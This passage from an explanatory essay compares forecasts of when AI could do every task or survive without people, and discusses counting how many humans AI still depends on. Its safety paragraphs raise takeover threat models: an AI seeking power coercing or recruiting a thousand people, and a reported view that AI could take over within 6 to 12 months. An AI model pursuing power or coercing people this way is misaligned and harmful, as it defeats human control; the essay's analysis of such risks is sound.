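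The largest survey that includes physical work is from 2023, so it is out of date. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

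The 69-year gap makes little sense, because a machine that could do every task could also do every job. One reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that the respondents probably hadn't thought carefully about the question on jobs. The word "occupation" may instead have made them imagine real workplaces with all their odd duties. Either way, an answer that changes this much with the wording is poor support for Lee's late dates or anyone else's.

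| Forecast | What has to happen | When | Includes physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI could survive and multiply if everyone died | More likely than not by 2036 | Yes, with the machines in place |
| Lee, in Asterisk | The same | Median of 50 years | Yes, with the machines in place |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Machines could do every task | 50% by 2047 | Yes, but only in principle |
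| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Yes, but only in principle |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Erdil, in Patel | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 | Not specified |

### How many people does AI still need?

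Cotra has proposed counting the people AI needs and tracking how the number changes. She would map the whole industry behind AI, including its workers, machines and power stations, and ask how many of the workers could die without affecting the AI systems. Nobody has done the count, but she guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people.

If the number is 30 million, it would have to halve about 25 times to fall to one, or roughly every five months to get there in ten years. But it might not fall steadily. It might rise at first as companies build more fabs and data centres, then drop quickly if one kind of robot learns many jobs at once.

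The answer also depends on which people are counted and how long the machines must manage without them. Power-station operators might be needed within hours, while the engineers who build chip-making machines might not be needed for years. If AI depends on mechanics, it also depends indirectly on the people who grow their food.

The number of people AI would still need matters for safety well before it reaches zero. Cotra says there is a big difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand, because an AI trying to seize power might be able to coerce or recruit a thousand. She asked Lee about a society in which AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. He thought this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions.

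Some researchers think AI could take over much sooner than machines are expected to become self-sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they did, they would almost certainly still need many people.

### What would change their minds

Cotra would look for steady improvement in robot hands and steady growth in the number of humanoids companies make. She would also watch whether general-purpose robots get better at coping with small changes around them, as Google DeepMind's did in demonstrations last year. If that progress stalled, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also expect robots of any kind to take over more of the work in fabs and power production within the next few years. If they didn't, she would conclude that progress was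 slower than she had thought.

Lee would change his mind if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and much more common sooner than he expects. Their hands could be poor, as long as the robots were cheap and reliable. Production well above 500,000 a year would be a strong sign, because it would mean suppliers had overcome the present shortage of precision gears. Even then, Lee would want to know how much the robots cost to repair.

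Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success in this earlier test of the software would support Cotra's view that better AI can make existing robots more useful, but it would not show that the robots could keep working without frequent repairs by people.

If specialised robots bolted to the floor took over 95% of the work in fabs, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects that much automation anyway, with people carrying parts and repairing the robots. The number of technicians who remain would be a better test. Lee's view would gain support if a fab went from 100 technicians to five and then kept those five for a decade while its output grew, whereas several years with no technicians at the fab or its suppliers would support Cotra's.
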